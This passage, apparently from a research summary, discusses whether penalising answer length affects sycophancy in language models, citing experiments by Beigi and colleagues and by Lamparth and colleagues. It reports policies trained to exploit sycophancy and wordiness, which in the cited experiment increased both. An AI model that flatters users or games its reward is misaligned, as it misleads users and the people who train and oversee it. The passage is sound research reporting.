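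However, in a 2026 experiment by Beigi and colleagues that the paper cites, training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or wordiness increased both. Lamparth and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that the link between length and sycophancy reverses when human and LLM judges disagree, but that claim does not appear in the current paper. Developers therefore can't assume that shorter answers will be either more or less sycophantic. None of these experiments measured kind or encouraging wording separately from agreement, so the effect of a length penalty on warmth is unknown.
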